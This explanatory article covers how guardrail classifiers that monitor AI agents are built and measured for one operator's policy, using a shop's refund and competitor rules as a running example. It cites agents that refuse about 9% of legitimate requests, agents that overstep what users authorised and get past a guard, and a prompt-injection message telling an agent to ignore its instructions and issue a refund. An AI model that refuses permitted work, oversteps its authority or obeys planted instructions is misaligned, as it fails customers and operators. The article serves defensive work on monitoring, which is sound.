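# Training guardrail classifiers for one operator's policy from a few labelled examples, and the risk of over-blocking

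## What a guard for one operator's policy does, and what its false alarms cost

A guardrail classifier is a model that checks an AI system's messages or actions against a set of rules and flags those that break them. Businesses run these classifiers alongside AI agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) uses other software to carry out a task for a person. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as having three parts: the model, the tools it can call (such as functions that look up an order or send an email) and the instructions that set its behaviour. The organisation that deploys the agent is its operator. An operator usually has its own rules about who may receive money or what the agent may tell customers, and its written rules for one deployment form the policy. Messages and actions are violating if the policy forbids them and compliant if it permits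 them. A guard is a guardrail classifier, separate from the agent, that uses the policy to judge what the agent reads, writes or proposes to do.

For example, a shop might have a support agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. The shop's policy requires a supervisor's approval on record for any refund above $200 and forbids the agent from disparaging competitors.

Writing both into the agent's instructions helps a great deal but does not fully enforce them. In *AgentPolicyForge*, a study from Amazon's cloud division AWS, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) sent an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 requests that aimed to draw it into forbidden actions. Without the policy, the agent carried out a forbidden action in over 98% of those episodes. With the policy in its prompt, it did so in 13–15%, but it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Because the 13–15% comes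 from attacks, it does not estimate how often an ordinary customer would get an improper refund. The results do show that an agent given the rules can still break them, and can also refuse work that they allow. An operator can train and measure a separate guard without altering the agent.

### Where a guard can stand

An input guard checks the customer's message before the agent acts on it. OpenAI gives the example of a message that orders the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. An output guard checks the reply before the customer reads it, and applies the shop's competitor rule. A guard can check a single tool call, which is an action the agent proposes to take through software. The check includes the call's arguments, which for a refund are the order number and the amount. A guard can also check the whole record of actions in a task.

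According to *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's agent toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the shop has one agent that sorts requests and passes refunds to another, an input guard attached to the refund agent never runs. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. The toolkit can also pause a run until a person approves a sensitive call.

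Some violations can't be detected from any single call. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, give the example of a shopping agent with a $200 budget that adds individually permissible items until the total passes the limit. Similarly, the support agent could issue two $150 refunds on one order. Whether that breaks the shop's rule depends on how the rule is worded, but a guard that receives only the second refund can't take the first into account. A check that runs after the task is over can report an improper refund but can't reverse it, so a guard meant to prevent the refund has to work from the record so far.

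### Why a general safety classifier misses these rules

*LPG* (2026) describes the usual guard as a lightweight classifier that screens text against a fixed list of harms, while operators now attach rules to particular tools, tasks and customers. A $450 refund without approval and the reply "their kettles are junk, buy ours" can both break an operator's rules, but neither contains hate speech or weapons advice, so a classifier that looks for harmful content is unlikely to flag either.

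Wen and colleagues measured the mismatch by pairing rules with records of what web agents had done and asking a range of models which pairs broke the rule. The collection had about 60,000 pairs, of which 42.4% were violations. Llama Guard 4, one of Meta's safety classifiers, was right 42% of the time, and Llama Guard 2 was right 58% of the time. A model would get almost exactly those scores by flagging everything and by flagging nothing, respectively, and Wen and colleagues report that the Llama Guard models put nearly all inputs into one class. Their own guard, a small model of 4 billion parameters, reached 90%, with the advantage of having trained on other records from the same collection. But Gemma 3 12B, a general-purpose model without that training, also reached 90%, so the task was not too hard for a model of Llama Guard 4's size.

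*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a milder result. On a curated set of violations, Llama Guard 3 caught 85% and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in an agent's data tries to redirect the agent, it caught 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. The rate of wrong blocks was about the same, but the miss rate was three times as high (46% against 15%). So some skill carries over, and how much depends on how close the operator's violations are to the harms the classifier learned. A rule about competitors is further from those harms than planted instructions, which are at least a security problem.

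### One rule for code and one for judgement

The refund rule may not need a classifier. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* shows how to turn a nearly identical rule, "Allow refund-agent to process refunds under $500", into a short condition on the amount in the tool call, written in Cedar, a language for access rules. A further condition can require that the approval status is "approved-by-manager". Software then checks each proposed refund against the rule before the tool runs. It gives the same answer every time and needs no labelled examples. This works only if code can read the relevant facts. If the shop's supervisors approve refunds by writing "fine, go ahead" in a chat, there is no status field to check. AWS also warns against subjective conditions, such as allowing a transfer when the amount is "reasonable".

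Code of this kind can block forbidden tool calls, but it doesn't check the wording of replies. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) coded rules for the retail, airline and telecom policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Without the checks, agents running on five models made at least 33 calls that broke the coded rules and changed something in the system. With the checks they made none, and the share of tasks they completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a drop small enough to be chance. The rules cover only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. On a separate benchmark, attacks that aimed to put harmful text in the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the checks on, against 41.0% without them.

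Enforcing the competitor rule requires a person or a model to judge meaning. "Their warranty runs one year and ours runs two" is a factual comparison, which most shops would want their agent to be able to make. "People who buy there regret it" is disparagement. A list of competitors' names would flag the first sentence if it named the rival, and would miss the second. A policy-conditioned guard reads the policy text at run time, as the guard of Wen and colleagues does, so a new policy needs no retraining. A policy-specific guard learns one policy through training, usually starting from a small labelled set.

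### Counting the errors

A guard can err by flagging a compliant case (a false positive) or by letting a violating case through (a miss). Recall is the share of violating cases that the guard flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of compliant cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violating. The base rate is the share of real traffic that is violating. Many guards output a score and act when it is above a threshold that the operator picks, so the operator can accept more false positives to get fewer misses, or the reverse.

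A 1% false positive rate (FPR) means that the guard flags 1% of the calls that comply with the policy, not that 1% of its alarms are false. Suppose a guard checks 100,000 tool calls a day, 1 in 1,000 of them violates the policy, and the guard has 95% recall and a 1% FPR. On average, it would catch 95 of the 100 violating calls and wrongly flag 999 compliant ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be false.

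| | Violating | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Let through | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 flags, 95 are right, which is a precision of 8.7%. More than nine flags in ten land on legitimate work. If a person reviews each flag for two minutes, that is about 36 hours of work a day, nearly all of it spent on calls that were fine. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is

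precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When violations are rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate (FPR), *f*. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

The base rate affects precision just as much, and a test set can hide this if violations are more common in it than in real use. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go beyond their instructions, reports an LLM judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% FPR. The judge's precision is about 60% on the benchmark's test set, where 8.1% of cases are violating. At the shop's rate of 1 in 1,000, a judge with the same error rates would be right in under 2% of its flags. The benchmark also includes a guard that matches fixed patterns, which catches 86% of violations but has a 78% FPR and a precision of 8.9%.

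False alarms also add up within a task. An agent may make dozens of calls in one task, and a single wrong block can be enough to interrupt it. If the FPR is 0.5% per call and errors are independent, a false alarm interrupts about 22% of compliant 50-call tasks (1 − 0.995^50). Some evaluations therefore score whole tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026), for example, counts a safe task as a false positive if the guard intervenes at any step.

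Assuming that false alarms are independent is a simplification, and the measurements of Shang and colleagues suggest how rough it can be. One guard in their comparison wrongly blocked 2.4% of compliant calls and interrupted 2.8% of legitimate episodes. Another wrongly blocked 4.7% of compliant calls, about twice as many, but interrupted 12.2% of legitimate episodes, more than four times as many. The two rates cover slightly different calls, because the rate per call also includes compliant calls in attack episodes. Even so, an operator has to count interrupted tasks as well as wrongly blocked calls to know how many customers the guard will get in the way of.

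How much a false block disrupts work depends on what happens next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent. The guard's FPR was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. At that rate, 18% of tasks with 50 independent calls would have at least one false block, and Anthropic writes that ending the session each time would be a serious usability problem. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The trade-off for the low FPR was that the guard let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user authorised. This estimate is loose because it rests on only about nine missed actions.

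### Over-blocking and overreach

Over-blocking means that the guard stops legitimate work. Sometimes the guard applies the right rule but gets a particular case wrong. In other cases it enforces a broader rule than the one the operator wrote, which is overreach. For example, a guard for the shop that has in effect learned "do not mention competitors" will block the warranty comparison every time, and also the reply to a customer who asks whether a rival's charger fits the shop's phone. Both replies are hard negatives, compliant cases that look like violations, and blocking either one is a false positive by the definition above. But this guard would have an FPR of zero on a test set of ordinary conversations that don't mention competitors.

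Coded rules can over-block too. Two of the rules Sankar and colleagues wrote were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and those two rules stopped 164 of the 1,702 calls that their system blocked. On the attack benchmark, they ran the agent with permission to read but not to change anything. Completion of legitimate tasks dropped from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because those tasks needed changes. Successful attacks also dropped sharply, but that result means little without the completion rate for legitimate tasks.

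Operators can also easily overlook over-blocking. *Know how often your AI refuses a legitimate request*, from Alice, a company that sells guards and security testing for AI systems, lists typical cases. A customer who wants to close a dead father's account is told that the agent cannot discuss the topic, and one who reports a stolen card is refused because the message mentions fraud. According to Alice, the damage appears as abandoned conversations, support tickets, and teams that quietly turn the guard down until real violations get through. Alice has a product to sell, but the last of these fits what Anthropic saw with its own approval prompts. Users accepted 93% of them, and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. A reviewer who gets 1,094 flags a day, 999 of them wrong, is in a worse position.

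### The claim that a few examples are enough

Alice also sells a remedy, a guard trained for the operator's own policy. In *Introducing Guardrails Trained for Your Policies*, a post on the company's site, Issacharoff (2026) tells operators to write down a policy and upload "a few labeled examples of wanted and unwanted behavior". Alice then trains the guard within hours, and he writes that it detects accurately "without overreach or false positives". His example is a retailer whose agents must never disparage competitors, which is also the shop's second rule.

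This is a vendor's claim, and Issacharoff gives no error rate or test set to support it and does not say how many examples "a few" is. The training also uses more than the operator's examples. The post mentions adversarial examples from Alice's own collection, and Alice's *Your policy, enforced properly in 24 hours* describes a large model that labels further examples against the policy, a small model that learns to reproduce those labels, and repeated rounds of searching the customer's real traffic for errors. On its page about refusals, the company promises to report an FPR on the customer's own data and to tune the guard until it stops blocking what it should allow. That is a sensible service, and the need for it suggests that the guards produce false positives before this tuning.

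Taken literally, the claim means a false positive rate (FPR) of zero, which no finite test can establish. Even a looser version is hard to meet. If 1 case in 1,000 violates the policy and the guard catches 95% of violations, it must wrongly flag fewer than about 1 in 1,000 compliant cases for at least half of its flags to be correct.

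## Writing the policy and choosing which examples to label

Alice asks its customers for a written policy and some labelled examples, and any other way of building a guard also starts with these. The shop's second rule currently reads "never disparage competitors". Two support managers would agree that "their kettles are junk" breaks it, but they might disagree about "I'm sorry, those jars do tend to crack", or about a reply that passes on a genuine safety recall. If they can't agree, their labels won't give the guard a single rule to learn.

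### How far readings of a rule can differ

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured this kind of disagreement with models as the readers. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic has published for its Claude models, and had five open models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

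They also tested how the models interpret ambiguous rules. Each model applied the rules with an instruction to read them narrowly, with an instruction to read them broadly, and with no instruction. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, all five models tended on average to give the broad verdict when they had no instruction, though a few rules went the other way. These were principles of conduct rather than business rules, so the tendency may not hold for a shop's policy. If it does, a vague rule is more likely to cause over-blocking than missed violations.

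Rewording can remove much of the disagreement. He et al. prompted one model to read each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation, and measured the spread of verdicts as entropy, which is zero when all 12 readings give the same verdict. For a rule about torture and slavery, changing "must discourage and oppose" to "must not promote or condone" lowered the entropy from 0.265 to 0.027 on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting. Most of the seven people who compared the revised rules with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. However, a reply with a bread recipe clearly satisfies the new wording and arguably fails the old one, so the operator has to check that a clearer rule still means what it intended.

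### A rule that two managers would apply alike

A usable rule fixes what it covers, what breaks it, what it excuses and which facts count as evidence. The shop could write:

1. The rule covers every reply the agent sends to a customer. It does not cover what the customer writes.
2. A competitor is a company that sells the same kinds of goods and does not supply the shop.
3. A reply is violating if it says anything unfavourable about a competitor, its products or its customers, or agrees with a customer who does, unless clause 4 allows it.
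4. The agent may state a price, size, warranty or compatibility fact that matches the shop's comparison sheet, pass on a recall notice that the shop has on file, and express sympathy about one faulty item.
5. The evidence is the customer's message, the reply, and the sheet and recall file as they stood when the agent wrote the reply. Nobody judging the reply uses their own knowledge of the competitor.
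6. Clause 4 excuses only the statement it describes. If another part of the reply falls under clause 3, the reply is violating. If the case is still unclear, a manager decides.

Under Clause 5, the agent can't warn anyone that a rival's lid melts in a dishwasher if the sheet doesn't mention it, even when it's true. But it lets two managers settle a case by looking at the same documents. A shop that finds the clause too strict can add dishwasher safety to the sheet.

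OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for an open-weight policy-conditioned guard, recommends a similar layout of instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and safe content, and short examples from both sides of the boundary. It advises avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually" and sending ambiguous cases to manual review. Early testing suggested that 400–600 tokens (roughly 300–450 words) works best. The shop's six clauses fit within that length, with room for a few examples.

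OpenAI also advises stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, and there is some evidence that this helps. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studied cases where a model's verdict on a whole set of rules was inconsistent with its verdicts on the individual rules. Two revised rulesets, both with an explicit hierarchy and exemptions, made 17.8% and 21.4% of held-out scenarios consistent and only 4.0% inconsistent.

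Numeric rules need the same care. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) flagged 12 of 64 requirements for dialysis equipment as ambiguous. One pair gave limits for "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which limit applies at exactly 200. The shop's refund rule is similarly unclear at exactly $200 if the policy requires approval "above $200" and the staff handbook requires it "from $200". The rule should also limit the total refunded on an order, so that it covers two $150 refunds.

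Operators can find the remaining gaps by trying the draft on concrete cases. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask each rater whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and average the two answers. If *x* is the mean across raters, the disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which runs from 0 for consensus to 1 for an even split. If seven of ten managers firmly call a reply compliant and three firmly call it violating, the score is 0.84. A nine-to-one split scores 0.36.

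Asking a model how ambiguous a text looks is a poor substitute for having the managers argue over it. On 20 policies about campus speech, a model's ambiguity ratings correlated only weakly with disagreement among human raters. A panel of simulated raters did better, but its rank correlation was only moderate, at 0.48. A model can still suggest awkward cases for the managers to argue over.

### What one labelled example contains

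The guard that Shang and colleagues trained receives the request, the proposed tool call with its arguments, the policy, the state visible before the call, and the tool's definition. Their labels add a judgement, the policy clause that applies, and the supporting evidence. Most of this also applies to a reply, with the reply's text in place of the call.

| | A refund | A reply |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Customer wants $450 back for a broken mixer | "Does your lid fit a Brand X jar?" |
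| Proposed action | Refund $450 on order 4417 | "Yes, it fits." |
| Relevant state | No approval on record, no earlier refund on the order | Sheet lists the lid as fitting Brand X |
| Clause applied | Approval needed above $200 | Clause 4, compatibility |
| Label | Violating | Compliant |

The label should apply to the agent's proposed action, not the customer's request. If the customer demands $450 and the agent proposes $150, the case is compliant even if the demand was improper. For this reason, Shang and colleagues label the call the agent proposes. They also run each call and record the outcome, which helps with labelling, although a refund can go through even when the policy forbids it. They don't show the outcome to the guard, because it has to decide before the call runs.

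Labelled examples can easily leave out the state that a rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists eight kinds of violation that depend on facts the agent can't see, such as deleting an email thread that belongs to a live legal case. If a labeller looks up refund approvals in a system the guard can't read, two refunds with identical inputs can get opposite labels, and the guard has no basis for telling them apart. The operator can either give the guard the approval record or enforce that rule in code.

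### Twenty examples for the competitor rule

The table below holds ten pairs. Each pair keeps the customer's message fixed and changes one thing that matters under the rule.

| The customer | Compliant reply | Violating reply | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks whether the shop's lid fits a Brand X jar | "Yes, it fits." | "Yes, but Brand X jars break." | An added fault |
| asks about Brand X's warranty | "One year. Ours is two." | "Six months. Ours is two years." | The sheet lists one year |
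| asks whether Brand X is cheaper | "Yes, by $2." | "Yes, and it shows." | A jibe replaces the price |
| reports a cracked Brand X jar | "I'm sorry yours cracked." | "I'm sorry, they all crack." | One jar or all of them |
| asks which jar to buy | "Ours is bigger, theirs is cheaper." | "Ours. Nobody who cooks buys theirs." | An insult to the rival's customers |
| asks about a Brand X recall | "Yes, they recalled the large jar." | The same words | A recall notice is on file, or none is |
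| wants to return a Brand X jar | "We only take back jars we sold." | "We don't, and nor will they." | A claim about the rival's service |
| asks why the shop redesigned its jar | "Our old jar leaked." | "Brand X's jar leaked." | Whose jar leaked |
| calls Brand X jars junk | "I can't comment on other brands." | "You're not wrong." | Agreement with the customer |
| asks whether Brand X jars are safe for hot liquids | "I don't have that information." | "I don't know, but I'd be careful." | A hint |

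The compliant examples matter as much as the violating ones. Suppose the shop had collected ten insults about Brand X and ten replies about delivery times. A guard could then classify every training example correctly by flagging the rival's name, and it would have learned the overly broad rule "do not mention competitors". In the table, by contrast, "leaked" and "cracked" appear in compliant replies, several violating replies name no one, and the recall pair can't be classified correctly from the wording.

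*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard for harmful prompts, bases its training data on this pairing. For each kind of harm, its developers listed the words it shares with innocent uses and the innocent uses most likely to be confused with it. For arson, the lists include the word "accelerant" and fire investigation. The developers then generated harmful and harmless prompts that share topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. The report traces the method to work by Kaushik and colleagues in 2020, who edited documents just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on either the original or the edited documents failed on the other set. The shop can draw up the same kind of list for its own rule, with "recall", "broke" and "cheaper" among the shared words.

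The labelled set needs ordinary messages as well as near-misses, because most of what a support agent writes has nothing to do with competitors. In the HaloGuard data, 35% of the records are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harm, and 17% are ordinary, included to prevent false positives on everyday requests. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for agents, also uses violations of other rules as compliant cases. It limits the compliant cases to three for each violating one. For the shop, an unapproved $450 refund breaks a different rule, so it is a useful compliant example for the competitor rule. *Shieldstral* (2026) gets such cases with little effort by keeping the content fixed and changing the rule it is checked against.

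The operator should therefore add ordinary conversations to the 20 examples. The operator also can't use the 20 to estimate error rates in deployment, because half of them violate the policy, compared with perhaps 1 in 1,000 real replies.

### Measuring agreement between labellers

Before anyone trains on the labels, two managers should label the same replies without consulting each other. Suppose they label 100 replies:

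| | Second manager: violating | Second manager: compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager: violating | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| First manager: compliant | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85, but some of that would happen by chance, since both call most replies compliant. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ as the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ as the share expected by chance, the formula is

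κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

If the managers assigned labels at random but kept their own totals, they would both say "violating" in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of cases and both say "compliant" in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. So *p*ₑ is 0.65, and κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) gives a common reading of 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial agreement and anything above 0.8 as high. The managers' kappa is below both thresholds for strong agreement reported in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), which are 0.60 in one industry standard and 0.80 in many texts.

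Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on almost every item, if one label is rare. Suppose the managers label 100 replies from ordinary traffic, both flag the same one, and each flags two that the other passes. They agree on 96%, yet kappa is only 0.31. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human annotators agreed on 92.6% of items, but kappa was 0.067 because nearly every item was "correct". So the shop should measure kappa on a set with a fair number of violations and record the raw counts too.

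Shang and colleagues had 100 of their test cases reviewed blind and got 98% agreement. About half the cases were violations, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.98 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.96. But their rules concern things like amounts, dates and record ownership, and they had already discarded the cases that a coded check couldn't decide. Agreement will probably be lower for a rule about disparagement.

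The 15 disputed replies are the most useful part of the exercise. If the second manager keeps citing clause 3 for expressions of sympathy, clause 4 needs rewording. After the change, the managers should measure agreement again on new replies, since they have already discussed the old ones.

### Why the labels limit what a test can show

An accuracy test compares the guard's verdicts with somebody's labels. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out that accuracy is then the same as agreement with that annotator, and kappa is the same as accuracy corrected for chance. In the example above, the second manager would score 85% if the shop tested her against the first. On each of the 15 replies where the managers differ, any guard matches exactly one of them, so even a guard that agrees with both managers on the other 85 averages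 92.5% against the two. A guard that scores 99% against the first manager alone has learned to reproduce his reading, and the score is no evidence that his reading is better than hers.

A guard might judge better than the people who labelled its test, but the test is limited in its ability to show this. *CG-Probes* (2026) scored four guards on three kinds of label for patients' questions and compared the scores with the agreement between oncologists. Nine of the 12 scores were below the oncologists' own. The other three were one or two points above, which doesn't establish that a guard is the better judge.

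Label errors matter most for the false-positive rate (FPR), because the target is so low. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 test cases labelled "compliant" are really violating. A perfect guard would flag those five and get a measured FPR of 0.5%, five times the 0.1% the shop needs for half of its flags to be right. HaloGuard's developers report a similar problem with misses. They reviewed the harmful prompts their guard had apparently missed and judged most of them to be label errors in the benchmark. That conclusion favours their guard, but anyone who tests a guard should do the same check.

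### Google's method for choosing what to label

The ten pairs cover only the confusions that the managers thought of. Active learning uses a model to pick further cases for people to label. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how they did this at Google for ad-safety policies, with clickbait as the example:

1. A model that has had no training on the task gets a description of clickbait, and perhaps a few examples, and labels a large pool of ads. Fewer than 1% of the ads in real traffic are clickbait, and the model misses many of them.
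2. Software groups similar ads into clusters, separately for those labelled clickbait and those labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confusing the two.
3. Within each overlap, the software finds pairs of ads that lie close together but have different labels. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, they start with the pairs that cover the most ground.
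4. The team splits the expert labels at random, using one part to test the model and the other to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on those examples.
5. The retrained model goes through the process again, until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang tested this on an easier and a harder task, using two small models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion). For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, about 95% of them benign. Expert labelling took six rounds and about 400 training examples (450 elsewhere in the post) on the easier task, and five rounds and about 250 examples on the harder one. About 40% of the expert-labelled examples violated the policy. All the figures below are kappas.

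| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Nano-1, 100,000 crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Nano-1, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Nano-2, 100,000 crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Nano-2, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Training Nano-2 on a few hundred expert labels instead of 100,000 crowd labels raised its kappa by 55–65%. Nano-1 did no better with the expert labels, but it needed far fewer of them. No model came close to the experts' agreement with each other. The test cases came from the same boundary pairs as the training cases, so the kappas describe performance on hard ads and can't be converted into a false positive rate on ordinary ones.

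The data saving is smaller than the title suggests. Going from 100,000 labels to between 250 and 450 reduces the number by a factor of about 220 to 400. The title's factor of 10,000 refers to larger models in production, for which the post gives no results. The training count also excludes the expert labels used for testing, about 250 for the easier task and 150 for the harder one.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing examples well, because who labelled the ads, which ads they labelled, and how many of those were violating all changed at once. The post reports no run with a few hundred expert labels on randomly chosen ads. Krause and Chang stress label quality, and write that experts need to agree with a kappa above 0.8 for their labels to beat crowd labels reliably. The harder task improved with a kappa of 0.78, so the threshold is a rule of thumb. The shop's managers had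 a kappa of 0.57, which is closer to the crowd workers' kappa at Google than to the experts'.

*LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, comes closer to testing selection alone. The same large model labelled the texts in both arms, but one arm picked texts at random and the other favoured texts that the small model in training was unsure about. To reach 90% accuracy on public comments sent to the Fed, a simple linear classifier needed 875 labels with selection by uncertainty and 2,075 with random selection. DistilBERT, a small neural language model, needed only 10–20% fewer labels with selection by uncertainty, in a single run. Luccioli and colleagues attribute this partly to overconfidence, which makes a neural network's own uncertainty a poor guide to which texts to label next. Most guards are more like DistilBERT than the other models tested,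 so selection by uncertainty may reduce a shop's labelling less than the headline figures suggest. Google's method looks for similar ads with opposite labels instead, and may avoid some of this problem.

Both methods need a pool of unlabelled text. Luccioli and colleagues had 125,179 comments and 12,288 news headlines, and Google's process can run over hundreds of billions of examples. A shop that has just launched its agent has almost none. Even at 500 replies a day, with 1 in 1,000 violating the policy, it would need about 200 days to collect 100 violations. Old chats written by human staff can fill some of the gap, although people don't phrase things as the agent does, and a model can write synthetic examples. The managers can also carry out Google's third step by hand, by running the draft policy over a few hundred old replies with any capable model and labelling pairs of similar replies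 that got opposite verdicts.

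## Giving the policy and examples to a model without training it

With six clauses and 20 labelled replies, the shop can already run a guard. It puts the clauses and a few of the labelled replies into a model's prompt, followed by the customer's message, the agent's reply and the comparison sheet. The model returns a verdict and the number of the clause it applied. The model can be a general-purpose LLM or a policy-conditioned guard, and either way the shop changes the rule by editing text. The shop can't also use the replies in the prompt to test the guard, because the model sees their labels.

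### From company documents to a prompt

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, describe how they automated the writing of such prompts at the data-storage company Pure Storage. They start from documents that a company already has, such as product requirements and technical designs:

1. A model picks out the sentences that set a security rule or a limit on data. It sorts each into permitted inputs, forbidden inputs, permitted outputs or forbidden outputs, and another model checks the result.
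2. The system attaches examples from the documents to each rule. This produces a policy tree, in which every rule links back to its source.
3. Software turns the tree into readable text, with positive (compliant) and negative (violating) examples under each rule.
4. The text goes into two prompts. One makes an input classifier, which judges the user's message, and the other makes an output auditor, which judges the agent's answer. Both return a verdict and a short reason in a fixed format, so that other software can allow the message, block it or raise an alert.
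5. A security engineer approves each prompt, asks for changes to its text, or rejects it and has the pipeline run again.

Kholkar and Ahuja tried this on two internal applications, one for human resources (HR) and one for a security operations centre. Measured against policies that security engineers had written, the best model, OpenAI's o1, extracted only 53% of the HR rules and 19% of the security rules. Three other models extracted between 3% and 18%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a rule the model misses reaches the guard only if the engineer notices that it is missing. Both policies went into use after what Kholkar and Ahuja call minimal changes.

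They then tested the finished prompts on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application, including attacks. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| Model running the prompt | HR inputs | HR outputs | Security inputs | Security outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

With 100 cases, GPT-4o's 73% accuracy has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Kholkar and Ahuja put more work into tuning the prompts for GPT models, which may explain part of the gap between those models and the small ones. They don't report misses and false positives separately. If half the test cases were compliant and the errors fell evenly, GPT-4o would have wrongly blocked about 27% of the legitimate HR messages. They defend the result as a first layer of protection that leaves ambiguous cases to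 people, which may be reasonable for a security team but would be hard on a shop's customers.

The pipeline is also designed to lean towards blocking, because the agent may do only what its documents permit. In one published example, the HR classifier allows "Update my address on Workday" but blocks "My address is 21 Victoria St" because the second message contains personal data. An employee who sends the first message is quite likely to send the second next.

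### What examples in the prompt can fix

Adding examples to the prompt usually helps. In *Case as Judge* (2026), a study of content moderation, a prompted model without examples detected hateful content with 51% precision and 56% recall. With a fixed set of examples in the prompt, both rose to about 65%. Fine-tuning reached 81% precision and 85% recall. Across the study's five categories, the fixed examples added between 9 and 22 points, and fine-tuning added another 10 to 20. The study's own method did best, reaching 88% precision and 90% recall on hate. It finds the 16 labelled cases most similar to the new one and classifies it by a vote of their labels, without a classification model. This requires labelled cases, which the shop doesn't have yet.

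A conventional classifier trained on more violating examples will usually flag more. *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) argues that a prompted model instead treats the examples as typical cases and looks for similar content. Adding one extremely abusive comment to the paper's examples of toxic content reduced the number of comments the model flagged from 1,441 to 1,166 out of 5,000. In effect, a comment had to be worse before the model would flag it. If the shop illustrates disparagement with "nobody who cooks buys theirs", its guard may let the milder "I don't know, but I'd be careful" through. Mild violations are therefore better examples to put in the prompt.

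Examples can also cause over-blocking. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared kinds of examples on posts from the social network Bluesky. When the researchers replaced prototypical examples with contextual ones, Google's Gemma 3 went from 30 to 176 false positives in the sexual category. They suspect that several models matched superficial words or visual cues in the examples. This is a reason to include both replies of a pair from the shop's table in the prompt, not just the violating one.

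These results don't show how many examples to use, because each comparison changed the kind of example or the whole method, whether or not it also changed the number. Adding examples also can't make up for an approval record that the guard never receives, or settle a disagreement between the managers.

### Training a guard to follow whatever policy it receives

Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, writes that even frontier models tend to classify content in line with their own safety training. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he co-founded Zentropi, which makes a policy-conditioned guard called CoPE, but the probes described below support it.

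*CoPE* (2025) explains Zentropi's remedy, contradictory example training, which pairs the same text with policies that give it opposite labels. For instance, "Brand X recalled the large jar" complies with a policy that permits recall notices but violates one that forbids any mention of a rival's faults. A model must use the policy text to get both labels right, because judging the sentence by its general tone would give the same answer under both policies.

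This works only if the policies are unambiguous, so the developers also built a check called binocular labelling. They draft a policy and ask another model, Claude 3 Opus, to reword it without changing its meaning. A model then labels content using each version. A clear rule should give the same label in either wording, so differences can reveal where the policy is ambiguous. The shop could run this check on its six clauses in an afternoon.

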